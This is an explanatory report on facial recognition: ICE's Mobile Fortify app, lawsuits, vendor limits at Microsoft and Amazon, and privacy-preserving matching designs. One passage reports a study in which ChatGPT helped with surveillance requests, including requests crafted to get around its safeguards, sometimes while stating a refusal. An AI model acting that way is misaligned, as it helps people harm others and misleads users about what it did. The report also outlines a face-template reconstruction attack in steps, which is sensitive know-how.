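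An agent photographs somebody's face with the Mobile Fortify app, which sends the picture to the Traveler Verification Service. If the service finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingerprints, and the app compares them with the government's largest biometric database, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* reports that the agent gets possible matches with names, dates of birth and other details. The app connects records from the State Department, CBP, the FBI and individual states, according to 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*, which draws on the app's user manuals.

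| | Traveler Verification Service at the border | Mobile Fortify |
|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Airports, seaports and land crossings | Anywhere agents meet somebody |
| Can a US citizen decline? | Yes | No |
| How long citizens' photographs are kept | Until CBP confirms their identity | 15 years |
| How long other people's are kept | Up to 15 years | 15 years |

The app therefore subjects citizens to a storage period that CBP had used for foreigners. If an agent photographed Ana in January 2026, DHS could keep the picture until January 2041, even if it matched nobody.

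DHS explained in an internal privacy document from February 2025 that the app is meant "to identify aliens who are removable from the United States", and that agents don't know whether someone is a citizen when they first meet them. The document also says that ICE gives people no opportunity to decline, as 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* reported.

The argument has some force, because a person who is in the country unlawfully may give a false name, and a quick search could also clear a citizen who has left his wallet at home. Illinois describes how two agents stopped Jesus Gutierrez as he was walking home from the gym in Chicago. He told them he was a citizen but had no identification on him, so they handcuffed him in their car and scanned his face. The agents then accepted that he was a citizen.

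The search did help Gutierrez, but only after the agents had detained him. DHS's reasoning would also apply to everyone an agent meets, since he doesn't know anyone's citizenship. Illinois argues that Congress allowed DHS to collect biometric data away from the border only after DHS has started proceedings to remove someone from the country. With the app, agents collect the data first and use it to decide whether there is a case.

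By January 2026, DHS had used Mobile Fortify in the field more than 100,000 times, or roughly 420 times a day. Live facial recognition can scan faces much faster. Two police vans in Norwich scanned half that total in three and a half hours, but they could identify only people on a watchlist. Mobile Fortify's scale comes from its gallery, which lets an agent look up almost anyone who has a passport or has crossed the border.

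### The rules were easier to change than the software

In September 2023, DHS adopted a directive on face recognition that required testing for bias, let citizens opt out of uses unrelated to law enforcement, and forbade agents to take enforcement action based on a match alone. It also barred DHS from using the technology to target people "solely for exercising their Constitutional rights", according to the *Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit that EPIC and three US citizens filed in July.

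DHS withdrew the directive in February 2025, the same month as the internal document on Mobile Fortify. It had also dismantled its centralised privacy reviews before approving the app, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary of WIRED's reporting.

The opt-out and the short storage period for citizens were policies that the software didn't depend on, so DHS could drop them without rebuilding anything. The 2023 directive might not have stopped agents from using Mobile Fortify, because its opt-out didn't cover law enforcement. But it would have required them to find other evidence before acting on a match.

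### Can the app verify who somebody is?

DHS says in its public list of AI systems that Mobile Fortify helps agents with "identity verification", but WIRED's reporters concluded that the app can't verify who people are.

To verify Gutierrez's identity, the agents could have asked his name and compared his face with his passport photograph, if he had one. Mobile Fortify instead searches for whoever looks most like him. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search through 200 million images could return about 200 strangers.

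Conditions are also worse than at the gate. An agent photographs someone outdoors, perhaps at night, and that person may be frightened or turning away. The person may not be in the gallery. An American who has never had a passport or left the country might produce no match, and an agent could mistake this for a sign that he is in the country unlawfully.

During an immigration raid, ICE's facial recognition app returned two different names for the same detained woman, and both were wrong, according to a CBP official's testimony that 404 Media obtained for *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. ICE has nevertheless called the app's results a "definitive" determination of someone's immigration status. One case doesn't show how often the app makes mistakes, and DHS does not seem to have published an error rate.

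It is unclear who tested the app. According to MeriTalk, a government technology site, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) said that ICE "did not train, test, or evaluate" the app's models. CBP runs them, using software from the Japanese company NEC, and may have tested them itself. But DHS's entry for ICE listed testing before deployment as still "in-progress", although agents were already using the app.

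### From federal agents to local police

In November 2025, 404 Media reported that CBP had released a second app, Mobile Identify, for local police who help enforce immigration law under agreements with ICE. After a scan, the app tells the officer either to contact ICE or to let the person go. It doesn't give detailed information about the person, according to Just Futures Law (2026), an immigrants' rights legal group. By February 2026, the app was no longer in Google's app store.

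Withholding the details protects people's privacy from local officers, but it also weakens the human check. An officer might notice the mistake if the screen showed another man's name or date of birth, but has no details to compare when it shows only an instruction to call ICE.

Cox (2026) reports in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE's plan could give more than a thousand agencies access to a face-scanning app. An internal document describes the app as a way to check the identity of "the target of an operation" and, if necessary, to investigate that person's immigration status. According to Biometric Update, the app is probably Mobile Fortify under another name. It is unclear how ICE would train local officers, or whether someone could challenge a wrong match.

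DHS also wants a single system that can search faces, fingerprints and iris scans from all its enforcement agencies. To switch to it, DHS may have to make new templates from its old photographs, which it can do because it kept them.

### The people who watch the agents

The three citizens in EPIC's lawsuit had been observing immigration agents. One of them, Nicole Cleland, says that a Border Patrol agent walked up to her in a residential street in Minnesota and told her that he had "facial recognition". His remark doesn't prove that he identified her by her face. EPIC also accuses DHS of secretly collecting records on observers and protesters, and of punishing some by cancelling their membership of programmes that speed travellers through airport checks.

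EPIC describes how such records could spread. DHS built its Automated Targeting System to assess travellers and cargo, but agents can also upload a photograph and search by face as they would by name. The photograph then remains available for building new galleries, so a picture that one agent took to identify Ana could help another recognise her years later. DHS normally keeps these records for 15 years, but can keep them for 75 if it considers somebody a match to a watchlist.

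Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, uses court records from a Maine case to describe a similar route from ICE's records on people to CBP's border screening.

The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their right to free speech, but makes an exception for authorised law enforcement. EPIC's case may depend on how broadly the court reads that exception. DHS could argue that it needs to know who follows its agents in case someone obstructs them. EPIC argues that Congress did not intend the exception to cover people who merely exercise their rights.

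### Illinois sued too late

Illinois and Chicago sued DHS and its agencies on 12 January 2026 over the immigration operation that began in the city in September 2025. They challenged several practices, including face scanning, arrests without warrants and tear gas use. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet* suggested that the case could test whether a state's privacy protections can limit federal face scanning.

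On 30 November 2026 Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the case because the state and city had waited too long. To get an order against future conduct, they had to show a real and immediate threat on the day they sued, and by then the operation "had largely died down", according to Raw Story's *Judge turns Trump court victory on its head* (2026). Ellis wrote that her decision "does not condone" what the agents did and that she took no view on whether it was legal.

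Illinois and Chicago have until 1 February 2027 to file a new complaint. Judge Ellis advised them to limit it to policies that affect them directly and that agents are enforcing when they file, according to Focal News' *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026). A complaint about Mobile Fortify might qualify if agents still use the app in Illinois, but the state would have to show how scanning its residents harms the state itself. The people in EPIC's case may find it easier to show harm, because they say DHS still holds records about them.

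### Cameras in Hong Kong and Moscow

An American agent has to walk up to someone to scan their face with a phone. Hong Kong plans to add face search to a network of fixed cameras, which should reach 60,000 by 2028, or about one for every 125 residents.

The effect of Hong Kong's camera network will depend mainly on its gallery, the set of photographs it compares faces with. If the police search only for wanted people, the network will resemble the cameras in Croydon on a much larger scale. But residents have to register for an identity card from the age of 11, so the government holds a photograph of nearly every adult. If it let the police search those photographs, they could identify almost anyone the cameras film.

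Moscow has already used connected cameras against a peaceful protester. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the city's underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced prison for protesting. Police found pictures of the journey on Telegram. A week later they arrested him in the underground. He said they told him the face recognition cameras there had identified him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, under €300, for failing to give notice of a demonstration.

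In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had probably used face recognition twice, first to identify Glukhin from pictures and then to locate him. Russia's government didn't deny it, and the judges saw no other explanation for how quickly the police had found him. They ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. Russia had been out of the Council of Europe, the court's parent body, since 2022, so the ruling was unlikely to change what Moscow's police do.

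An agent can use Mobile Fortify to identify Ana when she is standing in front of him. Because Moscow had a camera network, police there could find Glukhin without an officer near him.

In Chicago and Moscow, the authorities already had the photographs, and the person in front of the camera didn't have to cooperate. The searches also cost little. At AWS's listed prices, 100,000 searches through 200 million faces would cost about $1,000, far less than the agents' wages. That includes running each search ten times, because the images would fill ten collections. A government that wants to stop a border system from spreading therefore can't count on technical difficulty or expense. It would have to limit who may search the gallery, or not build a searchable one.

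### Do people stay away from protests?

The judges in Glukhin's case warned that using face recognition against peaceful protesters could discourage others from protesting. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of how large the effect is.

*AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, is one of the few studies of actual protests. The economists compared Chinese local governments' purchases of face recognition systems with reports of local unrest. Governments bought more of the technology after protests, which would make a simple comparison misleading, so the study also used the weather, since people protest more on fine days. Good weather increased unrest less in places that had already bought more face recognition.

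This is fairly good evidence that the purchases reduced protest in China, but it doesn't show how. People may have stayed at home because they feared the cameras, or police may have arrested the organisers or sent officers to the right place sooner. The result may not apply to a country where protesting is legal and courts can restrain the police.

Most of the evidence from democracies comes from asking people what they would do. In a 2019 survey of about 1,100 Londoners for the London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises the city's mayor, 38% of those aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where police used live facial recognition. If the sample matched London's population, it included only about 150 people of that age, so the true figure could easily be eight percentage points higher or lower. The question was also about events in general, and people often don't do what they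 say they will in surveys.

The effect of face scanning is even harder to isolate in Chicago. The State of Illinois says that many residents became afraid to go to work, school or the doctor, but it attributes this fear to arrests without warrants. Someone who stays home because agents are arresting people in the street might do the same if the agents had no face-scanning app.

A campaign group could test the deterrent effect more directly by inviting several thousand supporters to a demonstration where police have announced that they will use face recognition. The group would mention the cameras in a random half of the invitations and count how many people from each half turn up. Some supporters would already have heard about the cameras, whichever invitation they received, so the experiment would probably underestimate the effect.

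## What limits do providers place on their customers, and do the limits hold?

Some companies refuse to sell facial recognition software to certain customers. Three large American companies announced such limits within four days in June 2020, after the police killing of George Floyd caused an international backlash. IBM said it would stop selling facial recognition technology for the foreseeable future, and its chief executive wrote to Congress calling for police reform, as Fortune (2020) reported. Amazon paused police use of its technology for a year. Microsoft said it would not sell to American police departments until the country had "strong regulation, grounded in human rights".

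IBM's decision was the simplest to apply because it treated all customers the same. Amazon and Microsoft kept selling to customers other than police, so each has to decide who counts as police and find out what its customers are doing.

### Applying to use Azure Face

Under Microsoft's Limited Access policy, new customers have had to apply since June 2022 before they can use Azure Face to recognise people. Existing customers had a year to apply. The policy doesn't cover face detection.

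Suppose the concert hall wants to recognise its members with Azure Face. It is eligible only if it works directly with one of Microsoft's account teams. It fills in a form, chooses its intended use from a list, and normally hears back within five to ten business days. Microsoft rejects forms sent from personal email addresses. It decides at its "sole discretion" and may later ask the hall to confirm its details again, but doesn't say how often.

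Microsoft's approved uses for businesses include checking identity, controlling entry to buildings, personalising shared devices, and finding faces in film and television archives. The hall would probably register for entry control. A guard's search after a fight in the bar fits none of the approved uses, so it would break the hall's terms with Microsoft. But Microsoft couldn't tell this from the request, which looks the same as one made at the door.

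Microsoft can automatically block a customer from using a whole function without approval. In *Azure AI Facial Recognition Error UnsupportedFeature*, a post on Microsoft's help forum, a customer approved for verification complains that its identification requests fail because it isn't approved for identification. But a hall approved to use identification at the door could also use it in the bar without triggering this error.

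Businesses can also register to find "duplicate or blocked users" and keep them out of a service or a physical space. The hall could apparently use this to enforce a list of banned visitors, but it would have to scan everyone at the door, as Rite Aid did. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's advice to avoid places where enrolment is "not optional", because banned visitors don't choose to be enrolled.

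### Do Find Similar and Group need approval?

Microsoft's approval rules originally seemed to leave out two of the four matching functions. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition* (2022) applied Limited Access in Azure Face to "Identify and Verify features only", and said that customers could use unlisted features without registering. On that wording, anyone could have used Find Similar to search a set of photographs for a stranger, or Group to sort the photographs by person.

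Microsoft's current list of features that need approval still doesn't include Find Similar or Group, but it adds the "face ID property". Without approval, a customer can get the position of each face but not the ID that both functions require. In practice, new customers seem to need approval for all four functions.

Microsoft doesn't name Find Similar or Group in any of the approved uses, or describe a separate approval for either. A bank approved only for verification gets face IDs, so it may also be able to group its customers' faces. Its terms would still limit it to the use it registered.

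### Buying access through another company

The hall can skip the application if it buys its entry system from a software company that Microsoft has approved. The company gives the hall's program temporary passes to the restricted functions, called *tokens*, which last an hour by default and a day at most. The company can grant only the permissions it has.

Microsoft makes the software company responsible for ensuring the hall uses the tokens only for the approved purpose. Microsoft logs each token's creation and use, and may stop a company that doesn't deal with abuse from issuing tokens. The logs might show an unusual burst of searches on a night when the hall was closed, but not what the searches were for.

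### Which police can't use Azure Face?

Every customer that sets up Azure Face must promise in Microsoft's online portal that the service will not be used by or for a police department in the United States. A reseller's client needs its own Azure Face resource, so it has to make the same promise. The ban also covers Microsoft's Video Indexer, a service that can identify faces in recorded video.

Microsoft's current guidance describes its ban on police use of facial recognition as covering state and local police, which apparently leaves out federal agencies such as the FBI and ICE. The ban also doesn't cover foreign police. But Microsoft forbids police anywhere to use real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras, such as body cameras, to identify people in uncontrolled settings. An app like Mobile Fortify would probably break that rule.

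Agencies outside the ban still need an approved use, and this requirement may restrict them more than the ban on mobile cameras does. Public bodies may use identification to help prosecute or defend a suspect police have already caught, if the suspect is an adult and the country has fair and independent courts. They may also use it in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, or to identify missing people and victims of crime. None of these uses would allow an English detective to identify an unknown wallet thief.

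Microsoft says it refused a Californian police department that wanted real-time recognition on body and dashboard cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*. This is the company's own account of one refusal, so it doesn't show how carefully Microsoft checks the customers it accepts.

### How Amazon's pause became narrower

Amazon's first announcement, on 10 June 2020, covered "police use" of its facial recognition technology without specifying what kind of police work. Amazon let organisations such as Thorn continue using Rekognition to help rescue trafficking victims and find missing children.

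Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* compared archived copies of Amazon's terms. The copy from 24 June didn't mention the moratorium. By 26 June the terms included it, but only for criminal investigations. Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely in May 2021 and denies relaxing it.

In May 2026, AWS's terms still included a pause on police departments using Rekognition's face comparison in connection with criminal investigations, except to identify or locate missing people. Police may use Rekognition to look for weapons in pictures, because that doesn't involve comparing faces.

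AWS's terms set rules for "Law Enforcement Agencies" that use face comparison in criminal investigations. A trained person must examine the evidence independently before anyone acts on a match in a way that could affect someone's civil liberties. The agency must tell the public how it uses the technology. It needs independent authorisation, such as a warrant, for sustained surveillance of a specific person, unless somebody is in danger of death or serious harm.

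AWS has detailed rules for police face searches, even though its pause seems to forbid those searches. It revised the rules in early 2020, before the pause, so they may be left over. Or AWS may consider the FBI a law enforcement agency but not a "police department", in which case the FBI could search faces as long as it followed the rules. When Computer Weekly asked whether the pause covers federal agencies, Amazon replied without answering the question.

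| | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | Required | Not required |
| US state and local police | Barred | Barred from comparing faces in criminal investigations |
| US federal agencies | Not barred, but need an approved use | Unclear |
| Foreign police | Barred from real-time recognition on mobile cameras, and need an approved use for anything else | Apparently the same as US police |

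AWS says it will suspend or end a customer's access if it determines that the customer has broken its terms. Microsoft asks people to report abuse and can refuse access at its discretion. Both companies therefore depend largely on someone noticing a breach.

### The FBI and the US Marshals

In January 2024, FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported that the FBI was starting Tyr, a project to customise Rekognition to find "nudity, weapons, explosives, and other identifying information" in images and videos. Neither the Justice Department nor Amazon would say whether the FBI had access to face recognition.

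Amazon said nothing in the disclosure indicated a violation. That is fair, since finding a gun in a picture isn't face comparison. But "other identifying information" could include faces, and Amazon didn't say whether it had blocked the FBI from using the face functions.

A plan by the US Marshals Service, which handles federal prisoners, is a clearer test. FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* reports that the Marshals were considering Rekognition for their prisoner records, though the project had not yet gone into use. The software would index every face in those records and search them for each new prisoner, to avoid creating duplicate records. This would be a one-to-many face search by a federal law enforcement agency. AWS could argue that preventing duplicate records isn't a criminal investigation, or that the Marshals aren't a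 police department, but AWS did not comment to FedScoop.

Charles Forrest, a former Amazon employee who sued the company in Britain, has made a more serious accusation. Documents from his case state that police had used Amazon's face recognition on the millions of custody photographs in the Police National Database. AWS denies breaching its pause, and Biometric Update had not verified the documents when it published *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*. The National Physical Laboratory found police using Cognitec's software to search that database. This makes Forrest's claim less likely, but police could still have tried Amazon's software on the same photographs.

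### What AWS knows about a military customer

In November 2026 The Guardian reported that Israel's military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv to use Rekognition. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* summarises the investigation, which relied on leaked documents and military sources. The military reportedly used the software early in the Gaza war to identify hostages and people it suspected of terrorist activity. The military declined to comment on its contracts.

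Amazon's pause on police use and its rules for law enforcement agencies wouldn't apply to an army, because an army isn't a police department and its main job isn't criminal investigation. Indexing 3.5 million faces in a month costs about $3,000 at AWS's listed prices, so the bill would hardly have stood out.

AWS responded that it has no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud. This is hard to reconcile with its policy of letting authorised employees see content that Rekognition processes. The military had also reportedly told Amazon about the upload. If AWS can't tell what its customers are doing, it also can't check whether police are obeying the pause.

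### What will AI assistants help with?

Users may ask general-purpose AI assistants to identify someone in a photograph. An assistant might recognise a celebrity without searching a gallery of faces, because its training data linked the celebrity's face to a name.

Microsoft sells OpenAI's language models through its Azure OpenAI service. The terms once forbade every customer to use it to identify people from their faces. In 2024 Microsoft changed the wording to forbid face recognition by or for American police departments. Biometric Update presents this as a further limit on police, but points out that police in other countries may now have more options. The change may therefore have loosened the rule for everyone except American police.

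A rule against naming people from photographs doesn't stop an assistant from helping someone build a program that names them. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, Hussain (2026) sent ChatGPT's public website 110 requests for help with face recognition and other kinds of surveillance, and reviewed every answer by hand. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plainly worded requests and 40 of the 55 designed to get around its safeguards. Some answers stated a refusal but still included detailed guidance.

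These numbers don't show how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general, because Hussain developed the requests by trying them on ChatGPT. Some of the requests described ordinary technical work, such as connecting face recognition to several cameras, which a building manager might want for good reasons. An assistant that refused all such requests would turn away many legitimate programmers. The study still suggests that people who want to build a surveillance system can get a lot of help from ChatGPT, often without disguising what they want.

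### Do the limits only send buyers elsewhere?

A customer that Microsoft or Amazon turns away can go to a specialist company. The US Marshals, for example, were considering Rekognition for their records but already used Clearview to find leads. British police have bought software from Cognitec and Idemia, and Mobile Fortify runs on software from NEC.

A specialist vendor can also add face recognition to another company's product. Kimery (2026), in *Vendor pitches facial recognition layer for Flock camera data*, reports that Vidizmo offers to search for faces in material that customers export from Flock's number-plate cameras.

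Buyers can also run a network trained with *ArcFace* on their own computers, so that no cloud company can refuse their application or close their account. A national police force can easily hire people to set this up, so Amazon's pause probably does little to stop one from using face recognition.

The limits could be a bigger obstacle for people with less money or skill. For example, a stalker with a personal email address couldn't get approval to search for faces on Azure today. He could build his own system, but he would need a suitable face recognition network and some programming skill, and many people would give up. This barrier is lower than it was in 2020 because ChatGPT will help with the work. PimEyes removes it for anyone who only wants to search the web for a face.

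A police force that loses access to a big cloud company could also face more public scrutiny, because it has to find a new supplier and justify the cost. But the scrutiny may come only after the searches begin, as it did with the Bureau of Indian Affairs and Clearview. Amazon's terms require law enforcement agencies to disclose their use of face recognition, but the FBI and Marshals' plans became public through the Justice Department's list of AI projects. The government requires such lists whichever company supplies the software.

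Police who change supplier can end up with better-tested software. Amazon had not submitted its algorithms to NIST by January 2024, according to FedScoop, while Idemia and ROC both appear in NIST's rankings. Better-tested software could reduce wrongful arrests, but it wouldn't help people who object to the search itself.

Researchers could measure the effect of Amazon's pause by asking the police departments that used Rekognition before June 2020 what they did next. If most had another product within a year and searched as often as before, the pause mainly moved business to Amazon's competitors. If many small departments gave up face search, the pause protected people in those towns, at least until a cheaper product became available.

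## Can the matching be designed to expose people less?

A provider's limits work only if its customers obey them or somebody notices when they don't, but a system's design can rule out some abuses. If the concert hall keeps no gallery of its members' faces, a guard can't search it after a fight and a thief can't steal it.

The hall could still check that Ana isn't lending her membership to Bea. It could store Ana's template only on her phone and compare it with her face when she shows the phone at the door. Or it could keep the template in a central database, encrypted with a key that only her phone holds. Either way, the hall can verify Ana only when she takes part. If it keeps an ordinary gallery that it can read, it can recognise her in any picture, even without her knowledge.

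### Four designs for an airport

In February 2024 France's data protection regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, about face recognition at airports. Airports and airlines wanted to use it to speed passengers through security, baggage drop-off, boarding and lounges. The EDPB's *Opinion 11/2024 on the use of facial recognition* (2024) compares four designs and doesn't cover border control or police use.

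| Where the template is | Who holds the key | Comparison | Proposed storage | Could it comply with the GDPR? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger's phone, or a printout | Airport | One-to-one | Until the passenger deletes it or it expires | Yes, with safeguards |
| Airport database | Passenger | One-to-one | Possibly until the passport expires | Yes, with safeguards and a good reason for the storage period |
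| Airport database | Airport | One-to-many | Usually 48 hours | No |
| Cloud | Airline or its cloud provider | One-to-many | Possibly as long as the passenger has an account | No |

In the first design, the airport makes the template when the passenger enrols and keeps no copy. Her phone shows the template as an encrypted QR code that only the airport can read. A machine at the checkpoint scans the code, photographs her, compares the template in the code with one made from the photograph, and deletes the data.

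In the second design, the QR code contains a key instead of a template. The machine fetches the passenger's encrypted template from the database and unlocks it on the spot. The airport adds its own layer of encryption, so a thief would need both keys.

The EDPB accepted these two designs in principle because passengers take an active part and keep control of their template or its key. A stolen phone also exposes one person, while a stolen database may expose everyone in it.

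The other two designs are encrypted too, but the operator holds the keys. The EDPB objected that one break-in could expose every passenger's data and that the operator could later use the data for something else. It also found that airports could speed up the queues in less intrusive ways. The 48-hour limit in the third design did not make it acceptable, because an operator can change such a limit later. US agencies already keep citizens' photographs far longer when they use Mobile Fortify than they did at the departure gate.

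The third design resembles the American departure gate, except that it compares each face with those of everyone expected at the airport over several days, not just one flight's passengers. If 50,000 passengers were enrolled and the false match rate were one in a million, a search for someone who had not enrolled would match them to a stranger about one time in 20. A one-to-one check avoids most of this risk as well.

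Even passengers' explicit consent isn't enough to justify any of the designs, because the airport must also show that the processing is necessary and proportionate, as the EDPB noted. Where no law requires anyone to check passengers' identity documents, airports shouldn't check their faces either, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition at airports*. The concert hall would also have to show that face matching is necessary, and a membership card with a photograph might work just as well.

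The EDPB's safeguards would also help people who never signed up. The EDPB recommends separate queues and cameras that don't capture people in the background. If passengers who have not consented may appear in the picture, the camera should run only when a consenting passenger starts it. At the concert hall, a camera that took a picture only after a member showed a code would not scan Bea.

Ana would still have to trust the hall, because it makes her template when she enrols and its machine handles the unencrypted template at every visit. She can't check that either copy has been deleted, although a regulator could inspect the machines.

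### Why a stolen template matters

If a thief steals the hall's face templates, members can't change their faces the way they could change stolen passwords. The EDPB also warned that a thief could use stolen templates and names to identify people elsewhere. For example, someone with the hall's gallery and the same face-matching network could photograph a member on a train and look up her name.

However, Ana's holiday photograph is already public, and anyone can make a template from it, so a stolen template may reveal little about her beyond her membership. It would reveal more about someone who has kept their pictures off the internet.

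A thief without the same network can't use the templates directly, because templates from different networks aren't comparable. He can get around this by turning each template back into a picture of a face. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) describes how such an attack works:

1. The attacker collects public photographs of faces, or generates artificial ones.
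2. He runs them through the target network and records the template it produces for each.
3. He uses these pairs to train a second model that does the reverse, producing a face from a template.
4. He gives this model the stolen template and shows the resulting picture to the same face recognition system or a different one.

He doesn't need to know how the target network works inside, but he does need to get templates out of it. This is easy with a network anyone can download but harder with Rekognition, because AWS doesn't give customers the templates.

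### How good does a rebuilt face have to be?

Published success rates for these attacks depend heavily on how success is tested. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) counts an attack as successful if a network other than the one attacked matches the rebuilt face to the real person. This test is sensible because a picture that matches the person only on the original network may not look like them at all.

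But the required similarity scores are low, at 0.1051 for one network and 0.1111 for the other. The researchers chose these thresholds to balance false matches against misses on their own test images. The surveillance system *City Sentinel* requires 0.35, though its scores aren't strictly comparable. A rebuilt face that scored 0.2 would count as a success in the study but might well be rejected by a real door-entry system. A high success rate in such a test doesn't mean that a thief could get into a bank account, especially if the bank also uses a liveness check.

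A low score can still be dangerous in a search. If the rebuilt face resembles Ana more than it resembles anyone else in a gallery, she comes first on the list, and the thief learns who she is.

These attacks also weaken the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in Zellmer's case against Facebook, which relied on a statement that nobody could reverse engineer a face signature. Facebook didn't store Zellmer's face signature, but where a company keeps templates for years, courts should not assume that faces can't be reconstructed from them.

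### Templates that can be cancelled

A *cancellable template* is one that the operator scrambles with a secret transformation before storing it. The operator applies the same transformation to each new picture before comparing it with the stored templates. If somebody steals the gallery, the operator switches to a new transformation.

Rotation is one example. In the two-number example, Ana's passport photograph is (1, 0) and her selfie is (0.96, 0.28), with a similarity score of 0.96. If the hall rotates both by 90 degrees, they become (0, 1) and (−0.28, 0.96), and the score is still 0.96. If a thief then steals (0, 1), the hall can change the rotation to 180 degrees. Ana's selfie is now stored as (−0.96, −0.28), and the stolen template no longer matches it because their score is −0.28.

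Rotating a template doesn't reduce accuracy. For a template of 512 numbers, it takes about 260,000 multiplications, which a phone can do almost instantly. But a thief who steals the rotation along with the rotated template can reverse it.

To prevent this, the operator can use a transformation that throws information away, such as rotating the template and then keeping only whether each number is positive or negative. The thief can't recover the exact numbers, but matching becomes less accurate. If each template had only two numbers, this method would sort everyone in the world into four types. The loss is far smaller with 512 numbers, but some pairs of images near the threshold will fall on the wrong side of it.

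The signs of 512 numbers still hold a lot of information about a face, so an attacker who knows the transformation might rebuild a rough likeness from them. Cancelling a template doesn't take back a likeness that a thief has already rebuilt. Because the hall can't reverse its templates, it needs new pictures of its members to replace them. If it has kept the old photographs for this purpose, a thief may have stolen those too.

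### Comparing faces without decrypting them

Ordinary encryption protects a template in storage, but a computer normally has to decrypt the template to compare it with another. *Homomorphic encryption* removes this step by letting the computer add and multiply encrypted numbers. The result is also encrypted, and only the key holder can read it.

Face matching is well suited to computing on encrypted data because comparing two templates of length 1 takes only 512 multiplications and a sum. Ana's phone could send an encrypted template to a cloud provider, which would compute the score without learning anything about her face. The score should match the unencrypted one except for small rounding errors.

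The main drawback is that arithmetic on encrypted numbers is much slower. Suppose one encrypted comparison took a hundredth of a second. Ana wouldn't notice the delay at the door, but a search through a million templates would take one computer nearly three hours. Programmers can shorten the search by processing many numbers together or using more computers. They can't easily limit it to the most likely templates, because the provider can't tell which encrypted templates are alike.

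Homomorphic encryption therefore makes verification safer with little extra computation, but it adds a lot of computation to large searches. It protects people only from those who don't have the key. If the hall holds the key, it can still decrypt every member's template, though its cloud provider can't.

### Blurred faces and patterned glasses

*Face de-identification* means changing an image so that neither software nor people can recognise the person in it, while keeping the information the image is needed for. For example, a doctor might need to see a patient's expression but not need to know who the patient is. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) surveyed 112 methods and grouped them by when they act.

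| When | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before the picture | Patterned glasses, stickers, make-up, projected light | May look odd and may fail in real conditions |
| In the camera | A lens or sensor that never records an identifiable face | Needs special hardware |
| After the picture | Blurring, or replacing the face with an artificial one | Somebody has the original, and re-identification is most likely |

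Most people know the third kind, which includes blurring and pixelation. The hall could blur the crowd before publishing concert pictures, but it might keep the originals, and the police could ask for them. Blurring a face also leaves a person's build and clothes visible, and Google Photos can already group pictures by clothes.

Replacing a face carries a different risk. Wei and colleagues say the new face shouldn't match anybody, because a match could shift suspicion to someone else. If software gave the thief in a security video an artificial face that resembled Bea, a police search might return her photograph.

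The first kind appeals to people who don't trust whoever owns the camera. Researchers have designed spectacle frames and stickers with patterns that confuse face recognition software. Early patterns often lost much of their effect once a real camera captured and compressed the image. Newer designs account for this and work better, but software that removes image noise may also remove the pattern.

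The survey also describes making patterns work against unknown commercial systems as a central challenge. A pattern that fools the network in a laboratory may not fool the one used with a police camera, and the wearer can't tell whether it has worked. Researchers don't yet have a standard test, so a success rate from one study is a poor guide to how well another design will work, or how well the same design will work on another camera.

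Altering a photograph before posting it online has a similar problem. If Clearview copies Ana's altered picture, its current software may fail to match it, but Clearview can keep the picture and try again with better software in five years. Ana can't change that copy or the pictures Clearview copied earlier.

### The EU's proposed exemption for verification

EU lawmakers are considering a rule that would favor the safer designs. In November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed an exemption from the GDPR's ban on processing biometric data. The exemption would apply to verification if the person being checked has sole control of what the check requires.

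It isn't entirely clear how much control the proposal requires. The legal news site Lexgo describes it as covering cases where both the biometric data and the means of verification stay under the person's control. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text from May 2026, refers to "the biometric data or the means needed". If the final text keeps "or", the second airport design might qualify too, because the passenger holds the key. Neither version would cover searching a gallery.

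The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the exemption in a joint opinion, which the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* date to 10 February 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they wanted the text to make clear that organisations should use less intrusive checks where reasonable. France was more worried, and warned that any organisation could introduce biometric checks "simply because the technology is available", according to Table.Media's *Digital omnibus* (2026).

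France's concern is reasonable, because the exemption would let an organisation use biometric checks without explicit consent. An employer could put staff members' templates on their phones and argue that the ban no longer applied. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, responded in its May text that organisations should prefer non-biometric methods where possible and choose the less intrusive of two equally effective methods. An employer whose staff could use cards instead, as at Serco Leisure, would probably fail that test.

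In the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026), one government objected to the new requirements and questioned whether the package still simplified anything.

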